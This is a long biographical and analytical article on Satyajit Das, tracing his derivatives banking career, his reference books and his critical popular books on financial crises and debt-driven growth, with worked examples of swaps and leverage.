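# Satyajit Das: From Derivatives Banker to Author and Financial Commentator

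## Education, banking career and derivatives textbooks, 1957 to 2005

Satyajit Das is an Australian former banker and corporate treasurer who wrote very long reference books on derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as an interest rate, a currency or a loan. He later became a critic of the industry that used them. People read him largely because he had sold and bought derivatives before he criticized them. By 2014, Bloomberg Markets magazine had listed him among the "Thinkers" in its 50 most influential people in finance (Business Standard, 2014).

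Das was born in Calcutta in 1957 to a Bengali family and moved to Australia at 12. He earned bachelor's degrees in commerce and law at the University of New South Wales and then an MBA at the Australian Graduate School of Management. He described himself to Jill Wong, in *Trading on humour*, as a lawyer and accountant by training. His author notes don't give dates for the degrees, but he started work in 1977, the year he turned 20, so he probably finished some of them while working.

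Das first worked at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, then for two American employers, Citicorp Investment Bank and Merrill Lynch Capital Markets. He stayed in banking until 1987, raising money for clients in the capital markets and dealing in derivatives. In *Investing in the Dark*, Pascoe (2006) gives Das's position at Merrill Lynch as derivatives director.

The swap market grew up during the 1980s, which made it a good decade to learn the trade. A swap is a derivative in which two parties exchange streams of payments, for example fixed interest for floating interest. Rajwade recalled in *Humour in derivatives* that bankers hardly used the word "derivatives" when he left banking in 1976. A 1981 deal between the World Bank and IBM made swaps famous. During the 1980s borrowers found that they could issue a bond in whichever market would accept them and swap the proceeds into the currency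 and type of interest they wanted. Euromoney's *Derivatives* treats this as a main force in opening up borrowing across borders, and dates the dealers' own trade association to 1985. Customers soon included bodies outside finance, such as local authorities. According to the Bank of England's *Local authority swaps*, some 130 British local authorities had dealt in swaps with about 80 banks by the time the local authority swap market closed in February 1989.

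Das spent those years on the sell side, meaning the banks that create and sell financial products. He later told Davis, in the interview *Europe will have far-reaching consequences for everybody*, that his side gave clients quantitative research "whether we believed in it or not" because it got them time in the client's office, and that bringing along a Nobel Prize winner was even better. On Bloomberg's podcast *How Finance Took Over the World* (2016), he recalled with some shame that one year his bonus was more than his father, a mechanical engineer, had earned in about a decade.

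In 1988, after a visiting fellowship at Macquarie University's centre for the study of money and banking, Das became treasurer of TNT, an Australian transport group with operations around the world. He stayed until 1994. According to the author note on AbeBooks, his duties included managing the company's cash, arranging loans and bond issues, and protecting its earnings from sudden moves in interest rates or currencies. The job took him from banking to the buy side, the companies and investors that buy what the banks sell.

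The two sides want different things from the same contract. The bank selling it wants a profit on each deal and usually doesn't want to keep the risk, so it passes the risk on to somebody else. A buyer like TNT wants to get rid of a problem in its own accounts, and it deals far less often than the bank, so it has fewer prices to compare.

TNT's treasury made money as well as getting rid of problems. Das told Bloomberg that companies in those days liked to run their treasuries as profit centres, which were expected to make money from the markets. In one year his made more than the transport business did, which alarmed him because "the business of shifting parcels around the world" was supposed to be the point of the company. He gave neither the year nor the figures, so it is hard to tell whether the treasury had done unusually well or the transport business had done unusually badly.

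Since 1994 he has consulted for banks and companies on derivatives and risk management, and has taught seminars on the same subjects in Europe, North America, Asia and Australia. The trade press treated him as an authority and, at least sometimes, as an enthusiast. In GlobalCapital's *Guru Foresees Correlation Market*, he predicted that a liquid market would develop within three to five years in contracts that pay out according to how closely different prices move together. He expected it to lower companies' hedging costs and give investors new kinds of risk to trade.

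Most of these dates and job titles come from notes that Das or his publishers supplied. InvestSMART's *The CV* (2012) gives the same ones, but it is weak confirmation because a press CV may well draw on the same notes. Journalistic accounts by Pascoe and GlobalCapital name the same employers. The only real discrepancy is in NPR's *Deep Read* (2010), which says he worked for banks for over 30 years. His career in finance was about that long by 2010, but he was a bank employee for only the first ten years.

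### How a swap works

One ordinary contract is enough to show most of what Das taught, and a good part of what he later objected to. Suppose a company agrees with a bank to pay 8% a year, fixed, on $100 million for five years. In return the bank pays the company a floating rate, one that moves with the market, on the same $100 million. That sum is the notional amount. The two sides use it only to calculate the interest, and neither ever hands it over. They settle the difference, so that in any year the company receives

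$100 million × (floating rate − 8%)

and a negative answer means that the company pays. With the floating rate at 6%, it pays a net $2 million. With the rate at 10%, it receives $2 million.

Why would a company want this? Usually because it already has a loan. Say it has borrowed $100 million from another bank at the same floating rate:

| Floating rate | Interest on the loan | Swap | Total cost |
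|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $6 million | pays $2 million | $8 million |
| 8% | $8 million | nothing | $8 million |
| 10% | $10 million | receives $2 million | $8 million |

The company's interest bill is now $8 million whatever happens to interest rates. This is a hedge, a position that cancels a risk the company already runs. If rates are 6%, a competitor that did nothing pays $2 million less, and the treasurer may have to justify the hedge. But a company that can survive an $8 million bill and might not survive a $12 million one has good reason to accept that. The Treasurer (2001) partly credited disciplined hedging of currencies and commodities for the fact that Australian companies came through the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998 largely unharmed.

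Without the loan, the same swap would be a bet on interest rates, because the company would have no $8 million bill to protect. It would gain $2 million a year if rates rose to 10% and lose $2 million a year if they fell to 6%. A treasury run as a profit centre can take such positions on purpose. The contract is identical in both cases, so an outsider who saw only the contract could not tell whether the company was hedging or betting.

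The bet is also large relative to the money involved. To get the same result without a swap, the company would have to borrow $100 million at a fixed 8% and lend it at the floating rate. The swap does this without anyone raising $100 million, so it is a form of leverage, which means using borrowed money, or a contract with the same effect, to take a position larger than one's own capital. If the company has $10 million of its own behind the position, a floating rate of 6% costs it a fifth of that in a year. Larger losses can come sooner. If the fixed rate on new five-year swaps also drops to 6% soon after signing, the company is committed to paying $2 million a year more than the going rate for five years, and getting out of the contract would cost it about $8.4 million at once, most of its capital.

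Totals of notional amounts also need careful reading. Das told Pascoe in 2006 that the derivatives market came to over $250 trillion, a figure so large that it can only be notional. The swap above would add $100 million to it, although the payments in either direction are $2 million a year. The total is therefore a useful measure of how much business the banks were doing but gives little indication of how much anyone stood to lose.

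The bank's profit does not appear in the contract. Suppose the bank can arrange the opposite swap with another dealer, paying 7.8% fixed and receiving the floating rate. The floating payments cancel out. The bank collects 8% from the company, pays the dealer 7.8%, and keeps 0.2% of $100 million, or $200,000 a year. Over five years that is $1 million, worth about $800,000 on the day of signing. The company sees only the 8% rate, and it can't know that 7.8% was available unless it asks other banks for a quote.

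Clients can easily compare banks' quotes for a plain swap, and competition keeps the margin thin. Once a bank adds an option or a second currency, no other bank quotes quite the same product, and the client would need the bank's own mathematical models to find the margin. In the interview with Pascoe, Das called this information asymmetry. He thought that perhaps a few thousand people in the world really knew the rules of the game, and that money tended to flow to them from everyone else. Inside the banks, too, traders knew things that their bosses and risk managers did not. Rajwade, who advised Indian companies, had come to much the same view from the client's side. He told them to use only derivatives that had transparent prices and were easy to exit, and says that his young friends in bank treasuries thought him negative for it.

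Das told NPR that when he began, derivatives were like insurance, a way for people to protect themselves against price changes. Gradually betting and leverage became more important, and banks were mixing what he calls "risk cocktails" for clients who wanted to take on risk. He also thought it would be easy to separate hedging from betting in law, by letting people use a derivative only if they could show an underlying risk that they were trying to manage. In the example, the company would have to show that it had the loan. This rule may be harder to apply than he suggests, because a company with a $100 million loan and $150 million of swaps has an underlying risk but is also betting.

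### The reference books

Das began publishing on this subject while he was still a client. His *Swap Financing* came out in London in 1989, a year after he joined TNT. It covered interest rate and currency swaps and some related instruments, such as caps, which pay the holder when an interest rate rises above a set level. The law firm Coudert Brothers and the accountants KPMG Peat Marwick contributed chapters.

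The book grew with the derivatives market. The second edition, *Swaps and Financial Derivatives* (1994), ran to 1,476 pages. The third, published in 2004, filled four volumes. Its revised version, *The Swaps and Financial Derivatives Library* (2005), was a boxed set with 75 chapters and 4,700 pages.

Volume 1 begins with forwards and options, the building blocks of most derivatives. A forward is an agreement to trade later at a price set now. An option gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to trade at a set price. The volume then covers pricing and how a dealer manages a book of these contracts day to day. One chapter covers delta hedging. An option's delta is how much its price moves when the underlying price moves by one unit. A bank that has sold an option on 100 shares with a delta of 0.5 can protect itself by holding 50 of the shares, but the delta changes with the share price,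 so the bank has to keep buying and selling shares to stay covered.

The second volume has chapters on clients who fail to pay, markets in which nobody will trade, and mistaken pricing models, followed by chapters on law, accounting, tax and bank capital rules. Volumes 3 and 4 are closer to a catalogue of products, ranging from exotic options to contracts on electricity, the weather, property prices and telecommunications bandwidth.

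The catalogue also includes structured credit, which means securities made by pooling loans and dividing the losses among investors in a fixed order. One chapter covers credit-linked notes and collateralised debt obligations, the best-known securities of this kind, and another includes structured investment vehicles, companies set up to hold such assets with borrowed money. Das was explaining to professionals how to put these products together in August 2005, and within about two years collateralised debt obligations and structured investment vehicles were in serious trouble. The work also had chapters on liquidity risk and model risk. Das wrote separate reference books on structured products and on credit derivatives, according to the publisher's note at InformIT.

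The publisher of the 2004 edition of Das's *Swaps and Financial Derivatives* aimed it at practitioners, and advertised that it took actual transactions apart to show how each was built, priced and hedged. According to Das's author notes, professional traders treat the books as standard works. Rajwade, who had no stake in them, gave this some support in 2007, when he called the library "the standard reference work on the subject" and said he had consulted it quite often. He gave its price as $450 and counted three volumes, though there are four. The Supreme Court Library in Queensland has the 1994 edition, and the Bank of Russia's library has *Swaps/Financial Derivatives* (2004). None of this shows how many people bought the books, but few general readers seem to have done so. Members of LibraryThing, a site for cataloguing personal book collections, list 9 copies of the boxed set and 304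 of *Traders, Guns and Money*, his first book about finance for a general audience. The same page also credits him with a 2017 manual on Amazon's cloud computing service, almost certainly by another Satyajit Das.

He has since made a show of disowning the textbooks. The author note for his newspaper column, The Independent's *Satyajit Das*, places them "in the distant past (which he repudiates)", but the note is too flippant to rely on. It also says that he went into finance because he was not good enough to play cricket professionally, and that his book *A Banquet of Consequences* (2015) would be retitled *The Age of Stagnation* for American and Indian readers, partly to confuse people and partly so that nobody would take it for a cookbook. The note at the head of Das's *At the Risk of Being Pedantic…?* (2026) no longer disowns the textbooks. It introduces him as a former banker and author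 of "numerous technical works on derivatives" before it mentions the books that most of his readers know.

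## Traders, Guns and Money, the financial crisis and Extreme Money, 2006 to 2011

In 2006, a year after the four-volume boxed set, Das published *Traders, Guns & Money*, a 352-page book about derivatives for readers who would probably never trade them. It covers much of the same ground as the textbooks, including swaps, pricing models and credit derivatives, but spends far more time on how banks sold these products and to whom. Das tells it largely through stories. Econophysics' *Credit Derivatives Meltdown & Book Review of 'Traders, Guns & Money'* (2007) calls them semi-fictionalized, which seems fair, since the opposing law firms in one are named Lucre & Lucre and Killem & Billem.

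The subtitle of *Traders, Guns and Money* is *Knowns and Unknowns in the Dazzling World of Derivatives*. Das adds a fourth category to the familiar known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. He calls it "unknown knowns", things that people in the business know but prefer not to admit. His main example is that greed drives most derivatives trading, although brochures present it as a way to manage risk. Most of the clients in the book believed the brochures, and Das's advice to them was "buyer beware". In an interview for SCMP's *Insider dishes the dirt on shady derivative trades*, he said that dealers jokingly called Asia the "Wild Wild East" because anyone who understood its inefficient markets could profit at the expense of those who didn't.

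### The noodle maker

Das opens *Traders, Guns & Money* with the case of an Indonesian noodle company he calls OCM. A large American investment bank is suing OCM for almost $540 million, and OCM's lawyers have hired Das to explain how the company came to owe so much.

OCM earned all its money in rupiah, so it had no currency risk on its rupiah debt. In 1995 it used a $300 million currency swap to turn that debt into dollar debt, because rupiah interest rates were about 12% and dollar rates about 6%. The bank took over the rupiah payments, both interest and principal, and OCM paid the equivalent in dollars. This saved about $18 million a year. OCM's finance chief saw no risk in the swap, because Indonesia's central bank was holding the exchange rate at around 2,000 rupiah to the dollar. But rupiah loans cost more largely because the rupiah might fall, so the $18 million compensated OCM for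 taking that risk.

In a later deal, the bank set OCM's floating rate at the end of each six-month period instead of the beginning and gave OCM a discount of 0.4 percentage points. Rates moved in OCM's favor, the bank offered to pay out the profit, and OCM took it. OCM made a little more on another swap. Das recalls that a sales manager he once worked for, nicknamed Nero, advised letting customers win something at the start to hook them. In Das's experience, such customers kept coming back even after they began to lose. OCM also had a reason to want trading profits, since without the cheap dollar interest it was losing money.

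Under the "double-up" swap that followed, OCM would pay a fixed dollar rate for five years, at a lower cost than an ordinary fixed-rate swap. In exchange for the lower cost, OCM sold options to the bank that worked against OCM whether dollar rates rose or fell. If rates rose, the fixed rate turned into a floating one, so OCM lost its protection just when it needed it. If rates fell, the deal doubled to $600 million, with the second $300 million converted at the old exchange rate.

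In July 1997 Thailand stopped defending its currency, and the rupiah soon followed the baht down. It fell to 8,000 to the dollar, then to 12,000, and recovered to about 10,000. American interest rates fell too, and the bank doubled the swap. What OCM owed, in its own currency, went from

$600 million × 2,000 = 1.2 trillion rupiah

to

$600 million × 10,000 = 6 trillion rupiah.

The difference of 4.8 trillion rupiah was $480 million at the new rate. Das puts the full loss closer to $550 million, more than all of OCM's capital and equal to about 30 years of the original interest saving. The first swap alone would have lost $240 million on the currency, which might have been enough to put OCM in serious trouble.

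The bank's traders now had a problem of their own. They had booked the profit on the deal on the first day, but the bank was paying them their share of it, 30% according to rumor, over three years. If OCM defaulted, the profit would vanish and the bonuses with it. So they cancelled the old swap and wrote a new one, under which OCM would pay $4 million a month and the bank would pay

max [0, $600 million × 7 × (LIBOR² × 1/LIBOR − LIBOR⁴ × LIBOR⁻³) × days in month/360].

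LIBOR was the standard interest rate on loans between banks. Both terms in the round brackets simplify to LIBOR, so the answer is always zero. The bank would never pay anything, and it could keep extending the contract for up to 30 years. At $4 million a month for 30 years, OCM would have been repaying $550 million at just under 8% interest. One of the accountants in Das's story asks whether this is a disguised loan, and it plainly is. OCM stopped paying after the first three payments, and the bank sued.

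Nobody can check the story, because Das doesn't identify the bank or the client. But the rupiah did collapse, and the figures are consistent with each other. Rajwade, the adviser to Indian companies, wrote in Business Standard that the book gave him a sense of déjà vu. That is some evidence that the sales methods, though not necessarily this formula, were familiar outside Das's circle.

### Bonuses and risk models

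Das thought the traders' behavior followed from how banks paid them. In *Perfect Storms* (2007), a talk he adapted from the book, he called the bonus system "the ultimate derivative trade". Traders get a share of the profits they make, but they don't have to repay their losses, though they may lose their jobs. Suppose a trader with a 30% share makes a bet that is equally likely to gain or lose $10 million. The bet makes nothing on average, but the trader can expect to collect $1.5 million and the bank can expect to lose that amount.

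Risk managers were supposed to stop this, but Das thought they mostly provided cover for their directors. When a headhunter once approached him about such a job, he asked for pay equal to the cost of insuring the directors' own shares against a fall in price, because he saw protecting those shares as the real job. The headhunter and the employer laughed, but Das says he was serious.

His main technical complaint was about value at risk, the figure banks used to sum up how much they could lose. At the usual 99% confidence level, it is the loss a bank should exceed on only one trading day in 100, but it doesn't measure how large the loss on that day might be. Das pointed out that a portfolio could satisfy a $10 million limit and still have a 1% chance of losing $1 billion. He tells of a bank that lost over $250 million in a day when its value at risk was $75 million. The risk manager told the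 board that, if anything, the model overstated the risk, because losses had exceeded the figure only once in several years. He was right about the frequency, since about two or three such losses a year would have been normal.

Das's longest example is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose partners included two winners of the Nobel prize in economics. Hedge funds are lightly regulated funds for wealthy investors and institutions, and many borrow heavily. After some losses in mid-1998, the fund's value at risk was about $35 million. By August its daily gains and losses had reached $135 million, and by September it had lost 92% of its capital. Fourteen banks put in $3.6 billion to prevent a disorderly collapse. The fund's models had assumed it could sell its positions quickly, but other traders had copied those positions, and when prices fell they all needed to sell at once. Das used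 the same mechanism to explain how a crash in the credit markets would work.

The talk also mentions losses on American sub-prime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with poor credit records), a point Das added after the book came out. Later editions of the book also added material. The revised edition, *Traders, Guns and Money* (2010), has 384 pages, 32 more than the original, and the publisher advertised it as explaining the role of derivatives in the global financial crisis. The German translation has an afterword of about 30 pages on the credit crunch. Neither addition can count as foresight. Chapter 9, on credit derivatives, is better evidence of foresight, because an Econophysics reviewer was already praising it in August 2007, writing that Das had "essentially predicted the current crisis".

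### "The Coming Credit Crash"

Das gave a speech under this title in 2006. He argued, as quoted by the bookseller ZVAB, that "risk is not better spread but more leveraged and (arguably) more concentrated". By contrast, Alan Greenspan, who had chaired the Federal Reserve until that January, thought credit derivatives made the system safer by moving risk from banks, which have little capital relative to their loans, to more stable institutions.

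Das made the case in more detail that October in *CDOs in the crumple zone* (2006), published by InvestSMART. He began with retired and wealthy people in Australia and New Zealand, who were buying the middle slices of collateralised debt obligations in the belief that they owned a diversified portfolio. In a pool of 100 loans of $10 million each, where a borrower who defaults repays nothing, the lowest slice might bear the first two defaults and the middle slice the next three. The pool is diversified, but the owner of the middle slice can lose everything if five of the 100 companies fail, and has no idea which five. Das also thought that the same companies kept appearing in these products. Traders were active in the debts of perhaps 500 or 600 companies, and only 100 to 150 of those were easy to trade, so an investor with several of these products might own much the same risk several times.

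Leverage made this worse. As an illustration, take a $100 million pool of loans with a $5 million slice that bears the first losses. A hedge fund buys the slice with $1 million of its own and $4 million borrowed from a bank. Ignoring interest, losses on the pool fall like this:

| Loss on the pool | Hedge fund loses | Bank that lent to it loses | Owners of the other slices lose |
|---|---|---|---|
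| 0.5% | $0.5 million | nothing | nothing |
| 1% | $1 million | nothing | nothing |
| 3% | $1 million | $2 million | nothing |
| 5% | $1 million | $4 million | nothing |
| 7% | $1 million | $4 million | $2 million |

A 1% loss on the pool wipes out the fund's own money, and the bank bears any further losses. If the bank made the original loans, it has sold the risk and then lent the buyer the money to take it. Most of the risk in the slice has then come back to the bank, although its accounts now show a loan to a hedge fund.

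Das took a real calculation of this kind from Fitch, the credit rating agency. A hedge fund could put up $10 million, borrow $50 million, and take the first $60 million of losses on $850 million of sub-prime mortgages. A loss of about 1.2% on those mortgages would wipe out the fund's $10 million.

He then described how the crash would unfold. A recession or some other shock pushes down the price of credit investments. Leveraged funds hit their loss limits and have to sell. The banks that lent to them demand more cash as security and cut their credit lines, which forces more selling and lowers prices again. Credit becomes expensive for sound companies and unavailable to weak ones, some of which then default, and the losses start the cycle again.

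### How much of the crisis he foresaw

Das described how a credit crash would spread, but he didn't identify what would set it off or which institutions it would nearly destroy. The publisher's note at AbeBooks is about right in saying that he "presciently anticipated many aspects" of the crisis. The Australian broadcaster Mark Colvin was too generous when he introduced Das, in the interview posted as iTulip's *Act now or we're doomed*, as someone who had predicted the crisis in 2006.

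The selling, the demands for cash and the withdrawal of credit all happened in 2007 and 2008, in roughly the order he gave. Two Bear Stearns hedge funds that had borrowed heavily to buy mortgage securities collapsed in the summer of 2007, almost exactly as in his account. But hedge funds turned out to play a fairly small part in the crisis. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Hedge Fund Failures*, relatively few failed after the turmoil began in mid-2007, and none of those failures threatened the financial system.

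The biggest danger was inside the large banks, but Das wrote in an October 2006 article that risk was moving mainly to smaller regional banks and investors. The FCIC, the official American inquiry into the crisis, found that the firms arranging collateralised debt obligations were increasingly keeping the senior slices, supposedly the safest. It singled out UBS and two of Das's former employers, Citigroup and Merrill Lynch. Das's article had warned about the lower slices but said that a buyer of the senior notes was diversified. Econophysics suggests that he was more doubtful about the senior notes' AAA ratings in the book, so the article may understate his doubts. By May 2007, in *Perfect Storms*, he listed the concentration of risk in a few large dealers among the main dangers, and cited Richard Bookstaber's book *A Demon of Our Own Design* on how financial risk had changed.

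He also missed the trigger, suggesting a downturn caused by imbalances in the world economy or some unspecified event. He mentioned sub-prime mortgages only as an example of leverage, with a joke about lending to people who can't pay you back, and didn't mention a fall in American house prices. He gave no date for the crash, and said only of its size that a recent sell-off had taken about $25 billion out of emerging markets and that credit markets were far larger. He wrote that he didn't know whether the crash was certain, but that it would be reckless not to prepare.

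Das was bolder once the trouble had started. In September 2007 he told Jon Markman, in an interview for *Are we headed for an epic bear market?* (2007), that the next serious phase would begin late that year or early in 2008. His timing was good, as the American recession began in December 2007 and Bear Stearns collapsed the following March. He also expected a very long bear market, perhaps like Japan's 13-year fall of 90% or the 15 years in which American shares had made no overall gain. American shares did lose more than half their value, but they were back above their 2007 peak by 2013.

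Other people were more specific at the time. Kyle Bass, an American hedge fund manager, bet that mortgage bonds would fall. Euromoney's *How to succeed in a crisis* reports that the mortgage fund he started in December 2006 had gained 463% by the middle of October 2007. A June 2006 paper from Drobny (2006) examined credit default swaps, in which the seller collects a regular fee and pays out if a borrower defaults. It argued that sellers had a reason to write too many swaps, because they earned income almost all the time and could lose no more than their capital in a crisis. That is a fair description of the insurer AIG, which the American government had to rescue in September 2008. Das was also not alone in warning about hedge funds. According to CFO, Fitch had warned that forced selling by one or more large credit funds would spread across the credit markets, and Das cited Fitch's work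 on the subject in his article.

Das deserves credit for explaining the danger clearly to ordinary investors, some of whom were being sold these products. An investor who took his advice in October 2006 would have saved a lot of money by avoiding the lower slices of collateralised debt obligations. His advice would have been less helpful for deciding when to sell other investments.

### Extreme Money

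The crisis gave Das a much larger audience. He appeared in the BBC documentary *Tricks with Risk* in 2009 and, as Penguin notes, in Charles Ferguson's *Inside Job* (2010), which won the Oscar for best documentary. His next book for general readers, *Extreme Money*, came out in August 2011.

*Extreme Money* is broader than *Traders, Guns and Money*. FinanceAsia's *Book review* describes it as a history of money that helps to explain the crisis but is not directly about it. Das begins with the invention of money and gold before turning to modern finance. According to Penguin's summary, he argues that people mistook money for an end in itself, when it only ever served to make the rest of life run more smoothly. In his view, finance should be a shadow of real things, such as houses and factories, but had come to dominate them. Das calls this financialisation, "the conversion of everything into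 monetary form".

Home mortgages are the clearest of his examples. Banks used to lend money for a house and wait for repayment. By the 2000s they were making loans in order to sell them, and Das had told Markman that sub-prime loans were "invented so that hedge funds would have high-yield debt to buy". By this account, investors' demand for debt drove the lending more than borrowers' need for houses. He extends the argument to climate change, where the obvious example is the trade in carbon emission permits, and to people who made vast fortunes without building anything of lasting value. His old treasury at TNT, which in one year earned more than the transport business, would have been another example.

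This claim is harder to test than the 2006 warning, because plenty of useful finance also turns things into monetary form, including the swap that lets a company know its interest bill in advance, and it isn't obvious where the useful part stops. Das was pessimistic about reversing the process. Andrew Hill of the Financial Times, in a review quoted by the retailer Mighty Ape, praised the book's charts of how risk moves and its range of references. He took its worrying conclusion to be that financialisation may be too deep-rooted to remove.

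The book was one of 14 titles longlisted for the 2011 Financial Times and Goldman Sachs Business Book of the Year Award, according to Porchlight Books' *The FT/Goldman Sachs Book Award Longlist*. It was a slightly odd choice, since the book attacks investment banking and an investment bank co-sponsored the award. The book didn't reach the shortlist, which Goldman Sachs (2011) announced on 15 September.

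The Economist reviewed it a month later, in *More luck than judgment*. The reviewer thought Das was well placed to comment because he had worked for investment banks and advised their clients, and noted that bankers and regulators had ignored people like him before the crisis. The reviewer enjoyed the anecdotes but thought the book, which has 514 pages in the Penguin edition, could easily have been 150 pages shorter without losing its main argument.

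## Slow growth, debt and newspaper columns, 2012 to 2024

After *Extreme Money*, Das wrote less about banks and more about countries. In early 2012 his main subjects were China and Australia, and by 2015 he was writing about debt, ageing, water and climate change as parts of one problem. He had warned in 2006 about investors who owned risks they couldn't see, and he now argued that whole societies had taken on risks that would only show up later. He set out this argument in *A Banquet of Consequences* (2015).

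### Spending next year's income

Das starts from the claim that strong growth is unusual in human history and that much recent growth came from borrowing. In *Defaulting into a world without growth*, his summary of the book in Firstlinks, he wrote that cheap debt squeezes several years' spending into a short period.

Suppose a household earns 100 a year and borrows 10 at 5% interest. It spends 110 in the first year. In the second it repays 10.5 and can spend only 89.5, a fall of nearly 19%, although its income hasn't changed. It can avoid the fall by borrowing again, but it has to borrow more each time:

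| Year | Income | Repayment due | New loan needed to spend 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 10.5 | 20.5 |
| 3 | 100 | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| 4 | 100 | 33.1 | 43.1 |

Businesses add to the trouble, in Das's account, because they mistake the extra spending for lasting demand and build too many factories.

He sometimes overstated the burden. In a *Next Economy* interview with Ritchie (2016), he put world debt at about three times world output and said that, with interest rates of 3%, the world economy would have to grow by about 9% a year to service it. But the 9% is the interest bill as a share of output, and the lenders who receive it are part of the world economy too. Even if borrowers took on new debt to pay all the interest, a debt of 300 would become 309, and an economy of 100 would only have to reach 103 to keep the debt at three times its size. That requires growth of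 3%, including inflation.

### Extend and pretend

After 2008, central banks cut interest rates to near zero and bought bonds with newly created money, a policy known as quantitative easing. Governments also spent heavily. Das calls these measures "extend and pretend" because he thinks they postponed the losses from the boom and left the debts in place.

Suppose a company owes a bank 100 and can never spare more than 2 a year. At an interest rate of 6% it defaults, and the bank has to admit a loss. At 2% it can keep paying the interest, so the bank renews the loan whenever it comes due and still values it at 100 in its accounts. In his book, Das writes that "low rates create zombie economies", a line Ghosh quotes in *A Banquet of Consequences*. The loan ties up money that the bank could have lent to a better company. Low rates also push up share and house prices, which sets up the next crisis.

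Das thinks environmental limits make it much harder for the world to grow out of its debts. He told Ritchie that water consumption was rising by roughly the equivalent of a River Rhine every year, and that food production would have to rise by about half by mid-century. Governments had also promised pensions and health care that they hadn't fully funded. He put American government debt at $18 trillion to $19 trillion, or about $40 trillion including those promises, which later generations would have to pay.

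Every solution therefore harms someone. Faster growth makes debts easier to service but uses more resources, and it adds to debt if it depends on borrowing. Inflation reduces the real value of debts but also of savings. Slower growth does less damage to the environment but lowers living standards and makes debts harder to repay. Inequality, which Das calls "economic apartheid", holds back growth and makes people less willing to accept sacrifices. He would prefer an early correction, while it is "serious but manageable", to a violent one later.

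He ends the book with a thought experiment about the changes this would take. According to the American edition's summary, Iceland has already tried it. The country let its large banks fail in 2008, their foreign creditors took much of the loss, and the economy was growing again by 2011. That is decent evidence for admitting losses early. But Iceland also had a currency that could fall and customers abroad to sell to, and the world as a whole has no outsiders to take its losses or buy its exports.

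### Objections and reviews

The main economic objection is that every debt is also somebody's asset. If a second household earning 100 made the loan in the example, it spent 90 in the first year and 110.5 in the second. Together the households spent 200 in both years, so the loan brought no spending forward. Borrowing raises total spending only if the lender would have left the money idle, or if a bank creates new money to lend. Debt can also pay for itself. If a household borrowed 10 to buy a machine and the machine raised its income by 2 a year, it could repay the loan in about six years.

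Das partly answers this in Firstlinks, where he wrote that around 85% of the debt of the previous 30 to 35 years had paid for consumption or existing assets rather than anything that builds wealth. He gives no source for the figure, which combines two kinds of borrowing with different effects. Someone who borrows for a holiday has less to spend later, but a loan for an existing house passes money to the seller. This may inflate house prices dangerously, but it doesn't use up the country's future spending. Das doesn't dispute that debts are also someone else's assets, since he expects savers to bear the loss when borrowers can't repay.

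He gave a better answer on infrastructure, telling Kaul (2016), in *Satyajit Das Tells Us What is Really Happening in China*, that the real issue was whether particular projects were appropriate. China had six of the world's ten longest bridges, while 40% of its villages had no paved road to the nearest market town.

Warren Bird, a reader who admired Das's knowledge of markets, commented under the Firstlinks article that productivity, as well as debt, had driven growth. Das gave productivity less weight than most economists do. He told Ritchie that most growth came from more people, and that world population had doubled twice in the 20th century but would not double in the 21st. The economic historian Angus Maddison, however, estimated that output per person rose nearly fivefold in the 20th century and population nearly fourfold. Population therefore explains a little less than half of the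 growth.

Reviewers mostly preferred Das's analysis of the economy to his remedies. In Australian Book Review in May 2016, Reuben Finighan called the survey of economic trends in *A Banquet of Consequences* "wide and compelling". But Das wanted a future of communal living, rationed electricity and no air conditioning, and Finighan thought the analysis far too thin to justify it. Economists such as Larry Summers and Paul Krugman had started from the same trends and recommended the opposite. Finighan complained that Das dismissed Summers's case for more public investment with an aphorism.

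Ghosh, a development economist in Delhi, agreed with much of the critique, but she thought politics could change things that Das treated as inevitable, above all the deregulation of finance. She also noted that he criticized Thomas Piketty for offering only taxes on capital and inheritance as a remedy for inequality, but offered none himself.

Partridge's MoneyWeek article, *A Banquet of Consequences*, recommended the book but quoted a more damaging objection from Steven Rattner of The New York Times, who thought that slashing debt in 2008 could well have caused a depression. If every household in the example cut its spending to 89.5 at once, shops would lose sales and dismiss staff, incomes would fall below 100, and the debts would be harder to repay. Das's preference for a slow correction avoids some of this, but it is hard to see how anyone could have managed one in the middle of a collapse.

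### The 2021 edition and the shorter books

Das wrote a 50,000-word update during the pandemic and published it as *A Banquet of Consequences Reloaded* in 2021. It covers economic policy's failure to restore growth, very high asset prices, climate change, Brexit, Donald Trump's presidency and Covid-19. In an interview for [i3] Insights' *The End of Growth*, he said the virus had merely exposed an unsound system, and that "if it wasn't Covid-19, it would have been something else". A restaurant that closes for a month can't sell the lost meals later, and if it has debts, it may not survive.

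He also predicted that the authorities would be unable to vaccinate most of the population and keep them vaccinated. Asked about his pessimism, he replied, "why is it so great to be optimistic?" He was right to worry that immunity would fade and the virus would mutate, but well over half the world's people had received a full first course by the end of 2022.

Reviewing *A Banquet of Consequences RELOADED* (2021) in Good Reading, Grant Hansen gave the book three stars out of five and said Das had misdiagnosed the problem. He argued that a country with its own currency can keep borrowing until it runs short of the capacity to produce things. He pointed out that the United States and Japan had run large deficits for 30 years "without a squeak of inflation", though American inflation was starting to rise sharply when the review appeared in May 2021.

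Das had long been interested in environmental limits. He and Jade Novakovic wrote *In Search of the Pangolin: The Accidental Eco-Tourist*, which Monash University Publishing dates to 2006, nine years before he made such limits part of his economics. *Fortune's Fool* (2022) applies the same concerns to Australia in 96 pages, arguing that a country living on its minerals has almost used up its luck. Das told Wilmott's readers that the book was short because of his "weary soul" and was most likely his last, but South First lists a later one, *Wild Quests* (2024), on ecotourism and people's relationship with wild animals.

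### The columns

Das reached more people through newspapers. He wrote a column for The Independent called "Das Capital", a pun on Karl Marx's *Das Kapital*. Monash University Publishing also lists the Financial Times, Nikkei Asia, Bloomberg and MarketWatch among the publications he has written for. The American finance blog Naked Capitalism ran some of his longer pieces.

Das reused his material freely. His MarketWatch article *China's Not So Miraculous Recovery* (March 2012) argued that the world was overestimating China's ability to support it. He made much the same argument in Naked Capitalism and The Independent. Almost four years later he gave Kaul some of the same figures, including an estimate that China needed $6 to $8 of new debt to produce $1 of output.

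Two pieces with nearly the same title, written ten years apart, show Das's usual method. In *All Feasts Must Come to an End*, Das (2012) compared China with Japan, which grew by 10% a year in the 1960s, 5% in the 1970s and 4% in the 1980s before it stagnated. He listed bad loans, wasteful investment, poor corporate governance and weak customers abroad, and concluded that China's rapid growth was ending too.

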